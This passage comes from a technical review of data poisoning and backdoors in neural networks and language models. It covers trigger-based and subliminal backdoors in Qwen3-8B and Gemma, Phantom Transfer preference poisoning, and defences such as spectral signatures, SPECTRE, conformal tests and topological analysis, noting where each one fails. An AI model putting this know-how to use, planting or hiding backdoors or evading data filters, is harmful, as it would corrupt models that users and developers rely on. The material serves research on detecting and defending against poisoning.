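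Their main experiment used subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output that has nothing to do with the trait. They told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words. The copy never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, it answered in German for 72.0% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

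The longer training does not explain this, because training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps produced no German. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced German at a rate of at most 4.0%. In a training set of 30,000 lists, the rate was zero when none or all of the lists were poisoned, and it peaked at 58.7% when 30% were.

Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern without subliminal learning. They fine-tuned a small network on handwritten digits from 0 to 4 that carried a white patch and the wrong label 7, along with correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. With 500 poisoned images, the network classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 raised this share to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s lowered it to 6.2%. In this case the clean images of 0 to 4 spread an existing backdoor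 to new digits, since the network nearly always classified patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7 even without the added images.

A likely reason is that the poisoned examples alone don't determine which feature causes the unusual response. Every poisoned list involved both the number task and the name Michael, so a model can fit these lists by changing its behaviour on the task in general. If the task is the stronger feature, that takes a smaller change in the parameters. Clean lists rule this out because they contain the same task without the response, so to fit both kinds of list, the model has to make the response depend on the name.

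Clarke and colleagues express this as a ridge regression with two features. Let b_task and b_trigger be the parts of the response that the model attributes to each, and let the poisoned examples demand a total response of 1. Training minimises

m(1 − b_task − b_trigger)² + [a + q(N − m)] b_task² + c b_trigger².

Here a and c are the penalties on the two features, with a much smaller than c, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned task, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. At the minimum, the demanded response splits between the trigger, the task and the part left unfitted, in inverse proportion to their costs. The trigger's share is

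b_trigger = 1 / (1 + c/m + c/[a + q(N − m)]).

As matching clean data are added, the last term shrinks and the backdoor grows stronger. Once that term is negligible, b_trigger is close to 1/(1 + c/m), which depends only on the number of poisoned samples. The number needed could therefore be nearly constant once the training set contains enough contrast. The experiments by Souly and colleagues probably had enough, because their pre-training data consisted almost entirely of text without the trigger, and their Llama experiments included one refused harmful request without the trigger for every poisoned example.

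The formula assumes that the trigger never varies in the clean data. Both roles of clean data appear together if c becomes c + (N − m)s², where s² is the clean variance along the trigger relative to the squared trigger strength. This extension is again only an illustration. With m = 5,000, q = 1 and the values a = 50 and c = 1,500 that Clarke and colleagues use for their plots, it gives:

| Clean examples added | b_trigger if s² = 0 | b_trigger if s² = 0.001 |
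|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 10 million | 0.77 | 0.30 |

Adding clean data at first helps the model identify the trigger. Later, the clean data outweigh the poison if they vary along the trigger. Clarke and colleagues saw the German backdoor weaken at very low poison fractions, but only once batches averaged less than one poisoned example, so the cause may be how training groups samples into batches.

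Other tests support their account of the two features. Removing the names from all examples eliminated the effect in all nine settings they tried. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions also reduced the German rate to zero, as expected when q is close to 0. In a model trained only on poisoned lists, activations shifted slightly towards those of a German-speaking model on all prompts, with or without the name Michael. In a model trained on the mixture, the shift was much larger for prompts with the name and nearly absent for prompts without it.

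A smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones, although the regression predicts that poison alone will never produce a strong backdoor. The effect also depended on the optimiser. With AdamW, which scales each parameter's updates by the size of its recent gradients, Gemma learned the German backdoor from a mixture of 15,000 poisoned and 15,000 clean lists. With plain stochastic gradient descent, it did not learn the backdoor at any of the three learning rates Clarke and colleagues tried, although those runs may have been too short.

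## Whether poisoned samples have a statistical mark

A defender who could recognise poisoned documents could remove them before training, even if 250 are enough to plant a backdoor. Recognising them would be easy if poisoned samples shared a measurable property that clean samples lack. Influence functions can rank samples by their estimated effect on a model, but clean samples can have large effects too. Researchers have therefore looked for a more specific mark in the network's representation, in the answers of trained models and in the curvature of the loss.

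### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Tran, Li and Mądry proposed that training makes poisoned samples stand out. A trigger predicts the adversary's label very well, so training should strongly push the network to amplify it. The samples with that label should then form two groups in the network's representation, a large clean one and a small poisoned one some distance away.

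The method has four steps:

1. Train a network on the whole suspicious dataset.
2. For each label, collect the representations of all samples that carry it and subtract their mean.
3. Find the direction in which these representations vary most, which is the top eigenvector of their covariance.
4. Score each sample by its squared component along that direction, remove the samples with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

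To see why this can work, let ρ be the poisoned share of the samples with one label. (ρ is usually much larger than ε, the poisoned share of the whole training set.) If Δ is the difference between the mean representations of the clean and poisoned groups, the covariance of all samples with that label is

(1 − ρ)Σ_clean + ρΣ_poison + ρ(1 − ρ)ΔΔᵀ.

The last term adds variance only along Δ. If it is large enough, the top eigenvector points roughly along Δ, and the poisoned samples get high scores. Tran and colleagues prove that this happens when

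‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ρ,

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Some threshold on the score then separates the groups, with less than a share ρ of each group on the wrong side.

Suppose the representation has two coordinates, both groups have variance 1 along each, and the poisoned group is shifted by 12 along the second. At ρ = 5%, the condition requires ‖Δ‖² to be at least 120, and here it is 144. The variance of the combined samples is 1 along the first coordinate and 7.84 along the second, so the method picks the second. The poisoned samples lie about 11.4 from the overall mean along that coordinate and the clean ones about 0.6, and a threshold halfway between these distances misclassifies hardly any samples.

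If both groups instead have a standard deviation of 5 along the first coordinate, and everything else stays the same, the condition requires ‖Δ‖² to be at least 3,000. The first coordinate now has the largest variance, 25, so the method uses that coordinate, along which the two groups look identical. It therefore removes clean and poisoned samples at the same rate, even though the groups are still 12 standard deviations apart along the second coordinate. The second coordinate would become the top direction only if the poison made up about 21% of the samples with that label.

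Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a trigger to a class of 5,000. Adding planes labelled as birds moved the class mean, a vector of length 78.8, by only 6.2. But it raised the largest singular value, which measures spread along the top direction, from 1,194 to 1,613. In most tests, removing the highest-scoring images left few or no poisoned ones. In the worst case listed for this network, 57 of 250 remained, but retraining cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%. The rate for a network trained on clean data was 1.2%.

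The same calculation on raw pixels did not find the poison, which supports the idea that training amplifies the trigger. The method also worked when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class, which increased the natural variation within the class. At most six poisoned images remained in those tests.

Other attacks leave a much weaker mark. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) keeps the trigger out of the training images. The paper reports a test in which the defender already knew the poisoned class and flagged 135 of its 800 images. In most pairs of classes, the flagged images included none of the 100 poisoned ones, because poisoned and clean images barely separated in the representation. Spectral signature detection is still used, however, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code.

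### Removing the natural variation first

The problem in the example with a standard deviation of 5 is common, according to Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021). In *SPECTRE*, they found that poison often separates from clean data in a direction where the clean representations vary little, while the top direction reflects ordinary differences between images. Flynn and colleagues found that triggers along low-variance directions of the input are the most effective against linear classifiers. If the same holds for representations, the best directions for an adversary are also the ones that a method that relies on the top direction is most likely to miss.

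SPECTRE first rescales the representations so that the clean data vary equally in every direction, an operation called whitening. In the example, this shrinks the first coordinate's variance from 25 to 1 and leaves the second at 7.84, so the poison determines the top direction again. But the defender doesn't know which samples are clean, and whitening with the covariance of all the samples would shrink the variance along the poison's direction too. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which approximates the mean and covariance of the clean majority despite the corrupted samples.

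The guarantee for this estimator assumes that the clean data are Gaussian and that the number of samples grows with the square of the dimension. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 images per class, far too few for the 4,096-dimensional representations. Hayase and colleagues therefore keep only the leading k directions. If k is too small, the poison's direction may be missing, and if it is too large, the extra directions have heavy tails that distort the estimate. They choose the k that gives the highest average outlier score after whitening. This removed 98.2% of the poison on average, compared with 76.5% for k = 20 and 86.8% for k = 100.

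SPECTRE's score is a compromise between two simpler ones. The first is a sample's squared length after whitening, which counts all directions equally and so works badly when the poison is weak and only a few directions reveal it. The second is the sample's squared component along the top direction, where the whitened data vary most. Because it ignores all other directions, it works badly when the poison spreads over several. SPECTRE uses every direction but gives exponentially more weight to those where the whitened data vary more. In one test with 500 poisoned images, scoring by the top direction alone failed to remove 118 of them, while the weighted score removed them all.

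These are the attack success rates, in percent, after each defence and retraining:

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Top direction | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 0.1 |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7 | 83.4 | 0.0 |
| Three different pixels | 500 | 99.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| Periodic pattern | 500 | 97.5 | 97.6 | 0.4 |

With 125 images, the older method made the attack stronger, because it removed clean images and left the poisoned ones. It also failed with 250 images, whereas Tran and colleagues usually removed nearly all the poisoned images when there were that many. Both groups used similar networks on CIFAR-10 but mostly different pairs of classes and triggers, so the strength of the statistical mark evidently depends on such details.

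Much of the improvement comes from robust estimation. For the one-pixel trigger with 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE found none of them without whitening, 51 when it whitened with the ordinary covariance, and 124 when it used a robust estimate of it. SPECTRE also removed every poisoned image in nine tests of clean-label attacks, so the statistical mark does not depend on wrong labels.

SPECTRE can also fail. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on backdoors in distilled datasets, which compress a large training set into a few synthetic images. SPECTRE separated the poison well in some tests on SVHN, a collection of house-number images, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL10, another image collection. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* proves that filtering with SPECTRE can prevent a model from learning a backdoor, but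 the proof covers only a simplified setting.

### When a backdoor is just another feature

All these tests assume that poisoned samples are outliers in some representation. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argued that no method can detect backdoors without an assumption of this kind, because a trigger is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data.

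A poisoned training set can be identical to a clean one. For example, 1% of the images might have a small red square in the corner and the label "plane", either because an adversary added the squares or because the images come from an airline whose logo is a red square. If the files are identical in both cases, any calculation on them gives the same result, so it either raises a false alarm about the logo or misses the attack. Kearns and Li's lower bound uses the same kind of argument, with two rules that produce the same training data.

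This argument also applies to mislabelled images. People can see that a dog with a red square is not a plane, but only because they know from outside the data what the label should mean. Without that knowledge, a detector can only measure that the square predicts "plane" better than the rest of the picture predicts "dog", and natural features can override one another in the same way.

Instead of the usual assumption, Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. Roughly, a feature is strong if training on one more sample that has it greatly changes the model's output on other samples that have it. They estimate these effects with datamodels, which are simple functions fitted to the results of training many models on random subsets of the data. They then look for a group of samples that strongly support one another's labels.

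Under this assumption, Khaddaj and colleagues prove that their method detects the backdoor. But *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* points out that the guaranteed version has to solve an NP-complete problem, so in practice they use an approximation. The assumption can also fail. An adversary may succeed with a trigger that is weaker than a naturally occurring feature, such as a watermark common to one class. A clean dataset also has a strongest feature, so finding that feature does not prove that anyone planted it.

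In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) start from the related premise that a few poisoned samples in a large dataset can work only if their effects on training reinforce one another. Hiding the source of this reinforcement should therefore weaken the attack. For models trained on captioned images, they search the dataset for signs of such a source, such as a phrase that recurs with otherwise unrelated pictures, which doesn't require training the model first.

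Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned samples and 5.4% of the clean ones. It failed against some attacks designed to evade it and removed samples from datasets that contained no poison. Li and colleagues expect these false positives because ordinary captions also repeat phrases. An attack may require the collective effect, but signs of that effect also appear in clean data.

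### Comparing a suspicious model with a clean one

A defender who has trusted clean data can instead check whether a model trained on the suspicious data treats an input differently from a model trained on the clean data. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* turns this comparison into a statistical test with a bound on its errors.

The test assumes that clean samples are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card dealt affects which ones remain. If a new sample is exchangeable with n earlier ones and all n + 1 are ranked by a fixed measure, the new sample is equally likely to take any rank, provided there are no ties.

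Conformal prediction uses this fact to attach a guarantee to any classifier. It needs a score for how atypical an input x is with a proposed label y. The p-value is

p(x, y) = (number of samples at least as atypical as (x, y)) / (n + 1),

where the count includes the new sample itself. The prediction set contains every label whose p-value exceeds a threshold c. For exchangeable samples, this set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − c, whatever the distribution and however poor the classifier.

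The test computes one prediction set from the clean data and another from the suspicious data, and flags an input if the two sets share no label. If both datasets are exchangeable with the input, the paper bounds the probability of a false alarm by 1 − (1 − c)², where c is the error probability allowed for each set. This bound is 9.75% when c is 5%. The derivation assumes the two sets are independent, although both are computed for the same input. Adding the two error probabilities gives a bound of 2c, or 10%, without that assumption.

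The paper's main theorem is that an effective attack always makes the clean and poisoned datasets separable by this test. Much of the work is in the definition of "effective". Suppose the threshold is 5% and an adversary wants a military jet with a trigger to be classified as an airliner. The attack counts as effective on this image if

- "airliner" has a p-value below 5% under the clean data, and lower than that of the correct label
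- "airliner" has a p-value above 5% under the poisoned data
- every other label has a p-value of at most 5% under the poisoned data.

The poisoned prediction set then contains only "airliner", which the clean set excludes, so the test must flag the image. The theorem makes no assumption about how the adversary chose the poison or how much computing power it had, and the test runs in polynomial time. But the definition uses the same p-values as the test, so the guarantee may not cover an attack that usually changes the model's answer while leaving the correct label's p-value above the threshold.

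The experiments trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs with a patch as the trigger. For each setting, the test examined 500 triggered and 500 clean images that the networks had not seen, here with a threshold of 5%:

| Dataset | Poison fraction ε (%) | Attack success (%) | Triggered images missed (%) | Clean images flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002 | 69.0 | 48.0 | 0.4 |
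| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 97.6 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Traffic signs | 0.002 | 1.5 | 99.7 | 0.2 |
| Traffic signs | 0.01 | 87.8 | 27.5 | 0.2 |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 100 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

The test misses fewer triggered images when the attack is stronger, as the theory predicts. The small poison fractions can understate how many different images were poisoned, because the researchers chose new ones in every epoch. On CIFAR-10, ε = 0.002% is one image per epoch, so over 200 epochs the network could have trained on up to 200 different poisoned images. These fractions are therefore not comparable with those for a fixed training set.

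The test also worked on a clean-label attack that used gradient matching. At ε = 1.1%, the attack succeeded in 35 of 100 trials. With the threshold changed to 15%, the test had a miss rate of 9% and a false-alarm rate of 3%.

The test detects when two models differ on an input. A shuffled training set is exchangeable even if it is poisoned, so a defender cannot find the poison by checking that dataset alone for exchangeability. Comparing the models requires trusted clean data, and the paper does not establish how much.

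### An attack can work before its mark appears

Spectral methods can also examine how a trained model responds to small changes in the input. They do this through the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, not the parameters. A backdoor might produce one direction of unusually high curvature in this matrix, aligned with the trigger.

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, calculates when this happens in kernel ridge regression, an exact model of very wide networks in the lazy limit. The model places m poisoned samples in a tight cluster at a point z and gives them all the same label, here 1. Let k(x, z) be the kernel's similarity between a triggered test input x and the cluster, with k(z, z) = 1. If the clean data have little effect near the trigger, the poison changes the output at x by

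Δf = k(x, z) × m / (Nλ + m).

This change creates a curvature of R(Δf)² along one direction, where R depends on the kernel and on the positions of x and z. While m is small, halving the number of poisoned samples therefore halves their effect but cuts the mark to a quarter. The mark cannot be detected until it exceeds the curvature from the clean data.

R determines whether there is a substantial delay. In a linear model, R is roughly constant, so Granziol expects no built-in delay. For a kernel whose similarity falls with distance r as exp(−r²/2ℓ²), R = r²/ℓ⁴, and the mark disappears as the triggered input approaches the cluster. With ℓ = 1 and a negligible penalty, the poison changes the output by 0.61 and creates a curvature of 0.37 at r = 1. At r = 0.1, it changes the output by 0.995 but creates a curvature of only 0.0099, because the triggered input is near a peak in the output, where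 the slope is almost zero.

Granziol calls such attacks provably undetectable by spectral methods, but the proof covers a narrower claim. The input Hessian of the squared loss is

∇f∇fᵀ + (f − y)∇²f,

and the calculation follows only the first term. The second is small if y is the adversary's label, which the model fits, but not if y is the true label. Near the top of the hill it is about the same in every direction, so it would not reveal the trigger's direction, but it does not vanish. The result also says nothing about the covariance of the representations, which is the spectrum that Tran and colleagues examine.

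Granziol's measurements on CIFAR-10 suggest that real networks can come close to the hidden case. At ε = 1%, adding the trigger to images from the nine other classes reduced the distance between their average last-layer representation and the target class to 20–30% of its original value. Their spread also shrank to 40–90% of its clean value. Training tends to pull everything with the same label together in the last layer, including the poison. Tran and colleagues looked at an earlier layer, where the network may still keep poisoned and clean samples apart. This could be one reason the choice of layer matters.

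In 110-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attack success rose before the top eigenvector of the input Hessian began to resemble the trigger. At higher doses, the attack still worked, but the resemblance sometimes fell sharply because the trigger had moved to the second or third eigenvector. A defender who checked only the first would have missed it, much as the top direction of the covariance can miss poison in representations. But for a trigger that warps the image slightly, which people find harder to see than a patch, the top eigenvector showed a grid pattern at ε = 0.1%.

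The same theory suggests that penalising the squared slope of the loss with respect to the input can weaken the poison without identifying the poisoned samples. The penalty also makes the model less able to fit ordinary data. At ε = 2%, increasing the penalty tenfold cut attack success from 82.1% to 6.6%, and accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%. Training five times as long recovered 3.9 points of accuracy but brought attack success back up to 70.7%.

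### Poison that no single sample seems to contain

In the attacks described so far, the adversary can say what the poison is because there is a trigger or a chosen target image. *Phantom Transfer* describes an attack in which this is unclear even to the adversary. The researchers took short, ordinary answers to general questions, removed those that referred to a particular target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom), and fine-tuned language models on the rest. The models still came to favour the target. To measure the effect, the researchers asked each model 50 versions of a question, such as one about its favourite religion, leader or country, and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on clean answers almost never named it.

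They then tried to remove the poison. One filter was a language model that knew the target and how the attack worked, but it flagged at most 5.8% of the answers, and removing these did not stop the attack. Having another model rewrite every answer did not reliably stop it either. These are the percentages for GPT-4.1 Mini after five treatments of the data:

| Target | Random 10% removed | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Classifier trained on known poison | All answers paraphrased |
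|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66 | 72 | 56 | 34 | 32 |
| Reagan | 78 | 78 | 82 | 56 | 24 |
| Stalin | 59 | 65 | 57 | 0 | 22 |
| United Kingdom | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 52 |

The paper calls the reductions from paraphrasing marginal, but in this model paraphrasing removed at least half of the effect for three of the four targets. Some of the effect therefore probably depended on the exact wording, though enough remained after paraphrasing to rule out wording as the whole explanation.

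The failure of the two spectral methods is limited evidence about whether poisoned samples have a statistical mark. The methods look for a small poisoned group within a clean majority, so they could not work on these datasets, where every answer came from the poisoned source. With ρ equal to 1, the term ρ(1 − ρ)ΔΔᵀ was zero. The researchers also used representations from a general-purpose text encoder, whereas Tran and colleagues used the network trained on the poisoned data, where training favored amplifying the trigger.

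The classifier gives better evidence that individual samples carry little information. It learned from labelled examples of clean answers and of answers poisoned for each of the four targets, but chose the right category out of five only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Even this small advantage becomes clear over many samples. Among 1,000 answers, guessing would get about 200 right, with a standard deviation of about 13, so getting 300 right would be very unlikely by chance. A defender who had comparable clean data and knew which targets to look for might therefore recognise a poisoned dataset without being able to identify the poisoned samples in it.

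The effect also crossed between model families. Answers written by Google's Gemma-3 changed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the open model OLMo-2. In a later test, Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of its answers and Catholicism in 12%, while Gemma-4-12B named Reagan in 6% and Catholicism in 38%. Subliminal learning usually fails across families. One explanation of subliminal learning is that the model passing on the trait and the model picking it up started from the same parameters, but this can't explain transfer between families.

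Success depended on the share of poisoned answers, not their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers worked as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000. For backdoors, by contrast, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned samples needed was nearly constant. A general preference has no rare trigger, so ordinary answers can counteract it, as clean data do in the ridge regression example when they vary along the trigger direction.

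Auditing the trained model worked better than filtering the data, at least for the simple version of the attack. When the researchers asked models directly about their preferences, a language model acting as judge flagged every evaluation of the poisoned models, but also 30% of the evaluations of a clean model. The audits did much worse on a backdoored version, in which the preference for Catholicism appeared mainly when a prompt mentioned Reagan.

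In an online discussion of the results, one of the researchers said the remaining question was "what is the poison?" In this view, a satisfactory answer would let someone recognise a poisoned dataset without knowing the target in advance. The paper tentatively suggests that different models learn similar associations during pre-training, so subtle patterns of wording and framing are linked to the same target in all of them. Answers to open-ended questions had a stronger effect, which fits this idea because such answers leave more room for these patterns. But in another experiment, text that openly praised the target mostly had a weaker effect than the filtered answers, which is hard to explain as a simple build-up of favourable hints.

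A reader replied that the poison is a structure spread across the whole dataset and takes effect only when training turns it into a circuit inside the model. If so, inspecting samples one at a time would not find it, and a defender would have to train a model on the data and examine what changed inside. *Phantom Transfer* likewise recommends comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, but does not identify which features of the data cause the effect.

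## What topology can say about poisoned data and decision boundaries

If poison is a structure spread across a whole dataset, a defender needs a way to describe the dataset's overall shape. Topology studies the properties of a shape that survive stretching and bending, such as how many pieces and holes it has. It ignores the exact distances and directions that most of the theories so far depend on.

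Two points in a shape belong to the same connected component, or piece, if a path inside the shape joins them. Betti numbers count components and holes. β₀ is the number of components, β₁ the number of independent loops around holes, and β₂ the number of enclosed cavities. A circle has β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 1. A hollow sphere has one component and one cavity but no loops around a hole, because any loop drawn on it can shrink to a point. The surface of a doughnut has one component, two independent loops and one cavity.

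To compute these numbers, a program builds the shape from points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. For k of 1 or more, it then calculates

βₖ = (independent k-dimensional cycles) − (independent cycles that enclose something filled in).

The three sides of an empty triangle form one cycle, so β₁ = 1. Filling in the triangle reduces β₁ to 0.

### Growing balls around the data

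As a set of separate points, a dataset has one component for every point and no holes. *An introduction to Topological Data Analysis* (Chazal and Michel, 2017) describes persistent homology, the usual way to find more structure. This method places a ball of radius r around every point and records how the union of the balls changes as r grows. Components merge when balls touch, loops appear when balls form a ring, and loops disappear when the balls fill the middle.

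The 96 clean samples in the earlier example occupy the four corners (±1, ±1) of a square, so there are four components at r = 0. At r = 1, neighbouring balls touch, which leaves one component with a hole in the middle. At r = √2 ≈ 1.41, the balls reach the centre and the hole closes.

Each feature has a birth radius b and a death radius d. When two components merge, the one born later dies. If both were born at the same radius, either may be treated as the one that dies. The persistence diagram plots every feature as a point (b, d). For the square, it contains three components at (0, 1), one component that never dies, and a loop at (1, 1.41). Points far above the diagonal b = d represent features that last over a wide range of scales. Analysts usually treat points close to the diagonal as noise.

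The bottleneck distance compares two diagrams by pairing their points. The cost of a pair is the larger of the difference in birth and the difference in death. A point without a partner can pair with the diagonal, at a cost of (d − b)/2. The distance is

d_B = min over pairings of (the largest cost of any pair).

Adding a poisoned sample at (20, 20) to the square creates a component that survives until r = 13.4. The bottleneck distance from the clean diagram is half of that, 6.7. The diagram is the same for one sample or four at that position, and for either label, but the damage to the linear classifier depended on both. The topology of the inputs therefore shows that an addition is unusual, but we can't use it to tell whether the addition is harmful.

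### One point in the middle of a circle

Suppose the data are 1,000 points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. Neighbouring balls touch at r of about 0.003, which creates a loop, and the hole closes at r = 1. If the dataset also includes a point at the centre, its ball meets the others at r = 1/2. The loop then moves from about (0, 1) to (0, 1/2) in the diagram, so adding 0.1% more data halves the lifetime of the dataset's main feature.

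This does not contradict the stability theorem, the main guarantee in the subject. The theorem uses the Hausdorff distance between two datasets, d_H, which is the smallest distance within which every point of each dataset has a neighbour in the other. It states that

d_B(diagram of X, diagram of Y) ≤ d_H(X, Y).

This is because if d_H = δ, the balls of radius r around X lie inside the balls of radius r + δ around Y, and vice versa. Any feature of X that lasts for more than 2δ therefore has a counterpart in Y whose birth and death radii differ by at most δ. If every point on the circle moves by at most 0.01, the hole still closes at a radius between 0.99 and 1.01.

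The point at the centre is at distance 1 from every other point, so d_H = 1 and the theorem allows the diagram to change by as much as 1. An outlier at distance 100 allows a change of 100, however many clean points there are. Chazal, Fasy and colleagues (2014) write in *Robust Topological Inference* that "even one outlier is deadly" and that the distance function behind the diagram has a breakdown point of zero, the same as the mean. Skraba and Turner (2020) write in *Wasserstein Stability for Persistence Diagrams* that such bounds are often very pessimistic about outliers. They prove alternative bounds for a distance that adds up the differences across all the pairs instead of taking only the largest.

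Stability also means that an attack altering every training image by at most δ changes no birth or death radius by more than δ. Shortcut patterns like those of Yu and colleagues can ruin a network's accuracy, but if they are small compared with the distances between images, they can barely change the dataset's long-lived features, so a diagram of the raw images is a poor way to find them.

### Limiting the effect of an outlier

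The ordinary method depends on the distance from a location x to the nearest data point, so a single point can change it completely. Distance-to-a-measure averages over the k nearest points instead:

δ(x)² = (1/k) × (sum of squared distances from x to its k nearest points).

The share k/N is the mass parameter. Persistent homology then tracks the region where δ(x) is at most r instead of a union of balls.

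Chazal and Fasy's paper gives a bound on how much δ can change when the data change. If an adversary moves m of the N points by a distance s, the bound simplifies to

change in δ at any location ≤ s√(m/k).

With 1,000 points and a mass parameter of 0.05, k is 50. Moving one point a distance of 1 changes δ by at most 1/√50, or about 0.14, so no birth or death radius changes by more than that. The actual change can be much smaller. If one point on the circle moves to the centre, δ at the centre falls from 1 to √(49/50), and the hole closes at 0.99 instead of 1/2.

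This protection depends on the share of poisoned points. When that share reaches the mass parameter, m = k and the bound is s, which is no better than the ordinary stability theorem. Moving fifty points to the centre reduces δ there to zero, and the hole again closes at about 1/2. A larger mass parameter would protect against more poisoned points, but it would also blur small groups of clean data.

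Another approach is to split the data, as the voting learners do to resist targeted poisoning. *GROS* (2024) divides a sample into six groups and combines their persistence diagrams with a robust rule. In simulations with a group of outliers, the combined diagram was closer than the ordinary one to the diagram of the clean data.

A robust diagram helps describe the clean majority, but for the same reason it hides a small amount of poison. A defender might learn more by comparing the robust and ordinary diagrams, though legitimate outliers would also make them differ.

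Outliers may matter less in real networks than in the circle example. In *Characterization of topological structures in different neural network architectures*, Świder (2024) studied how several kinds of network represent CIFAR-100 images and found that removing outliers changed the results little. But those outliers were not placed deliberately to do damage, and a point in the middle of a loop does far more damage than a typical outlier.

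### Islands and lines

Topology can also describe the shape of a classifier's decision regions and of the boundaries between them. A decision region is the set of all inputs that receive a given label.

Poison has its clearest effect in a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses only the closest training sample. Each sample determines the label of every input closer to it than to any other sample, and these inputs form the sample's cell. The decision boundary consists of edges between these cells, according to lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC, 2024). A mislabelled sample surrounded by correctly labelled ones turns its cell into an island with the wrong label. This adds a component to the region for that label and a hole to the region around the island.

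Suppose that 10,000 samples form an even grid on a square, with one class on the left and the other on the right. Changing one label deep inside the left half creates an island, which raises the number of components from two to three. The island covers only 0.01% of the square, so it barely affects average accuracy, but it is enough for an adversary whose target lies on it. If the classifier instead uses the majority label of the three nearest samples, the island disappears, because the two correct labels always outnumber the wrong one. With the 15 nearest samples, an island needs at least eight wrong labels close together.

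A linear classifier can suffer far more damage without any change in topology. Its boundary is a single straight line before and after poisoning, with one connected region on each side, so every Betti number stays the same even when the four wrongly labelled samples at (20, 20) tilt the line.

A backdoor need not change the topology of the decision boundary, even in a model that learns a feature. In Seddik and Seddik's quadratic neuron, poison bends the straight boundary into a parabola. Like a straight line, a parabola divides the plane into two connected regions without holes. The same holds in higher dimensions, where the boundary is a curved sheet.

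| Poisoned model | Components of the two decision regions, before and after | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, one wrong label in 10,000 | 2, then 3 | 0.01% of inputs misclassified |
| Linear classifier, four samples at (20, 20) labelled −1 | 2, then 2 | 48 of 96 clean samples misclassified |
| Quadratic neuron, ε = 0.5% and α = 5 | 2, then 2 | backdoor works on 68% of triggered inputs |

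A change in topology is therefore not necessary for harm, and the size of the change does not indicate how much harm there is.

Artelt, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations*, give another case in which only the position of the boundary matters. A counterfactual explanation describes what someone would have to change to get a different decision, such as loan approval. They prove that added samples can move the boundary of a linear support vector machine away from everyone the model rejects, so that each of them would have to change more. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, one added sample can move the boundary away from one rejected person. That sample extends an existing region and need not create an island.

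### Measuring the boundary of a trained model

The decision boundary of a deep network has no simple formula, so researchers estimate its topology from labelled samples. *Topological Data Analysis of Decision Boundaries with Application to Model Selection* (Ramamurthy, Varshney and Mody, 2018) showed why analysing each class separately is not enough. In one example, the first class has one component and no holes, the second has two components and two holes, and the boundary between them has one component and one hole.

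Their method has three steps:

1. Connect samples from opposite classes if they are close together, since the boundary must pass between them.
2. Connect samples of the same class if they share a neighbour in the other class.
3. Fill in the triangles and higher-dimensional pieces whose edges are all present, and repeat at increasing scales.

The distance at which samples count as close depends on how densely they lie near the boundary. This matters when a boundary has parts of very different sizes. In a test with 25 circular boundaries, loops of different sizes appeared at different scales when the distance was fixed, but all 25 appeared at about the same scale when it was adjusted locally. Ramamurthy and colleagues also prove that a related construction recovers the boundary's topology if there are enough samples near it. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), a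 survey, cautions that the number needed may be very large and describes later work that reduces it by selecting informative samples.

Ramamurthy and colleagues used the method to choose among trained models. They trained a classifier for each of the 45 pairs of digits in MNIST and scored its complexity by adding up the lifetimes of the components and loops in its decision boundary. The task of separating 0 from 4 scored 479. A model trained on 0 and 9, which scored 525, reached 96.08% accuracy on this task, while one trained on 0 and 5, which scored 1,058, reached only 63.41%. The resemblance between 4 and 9 may explain this contrast better than topology does. Models with scores similar to the task's also did better on average, but not when the comparison included only models simpler than the task.

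Their scores can be compared with the damage that Suya and colleagues did to support vector machines on three of the same pairs:

| Digits | Topological complexity | Rise in error at 3% poison (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | 400 | 2.4 |
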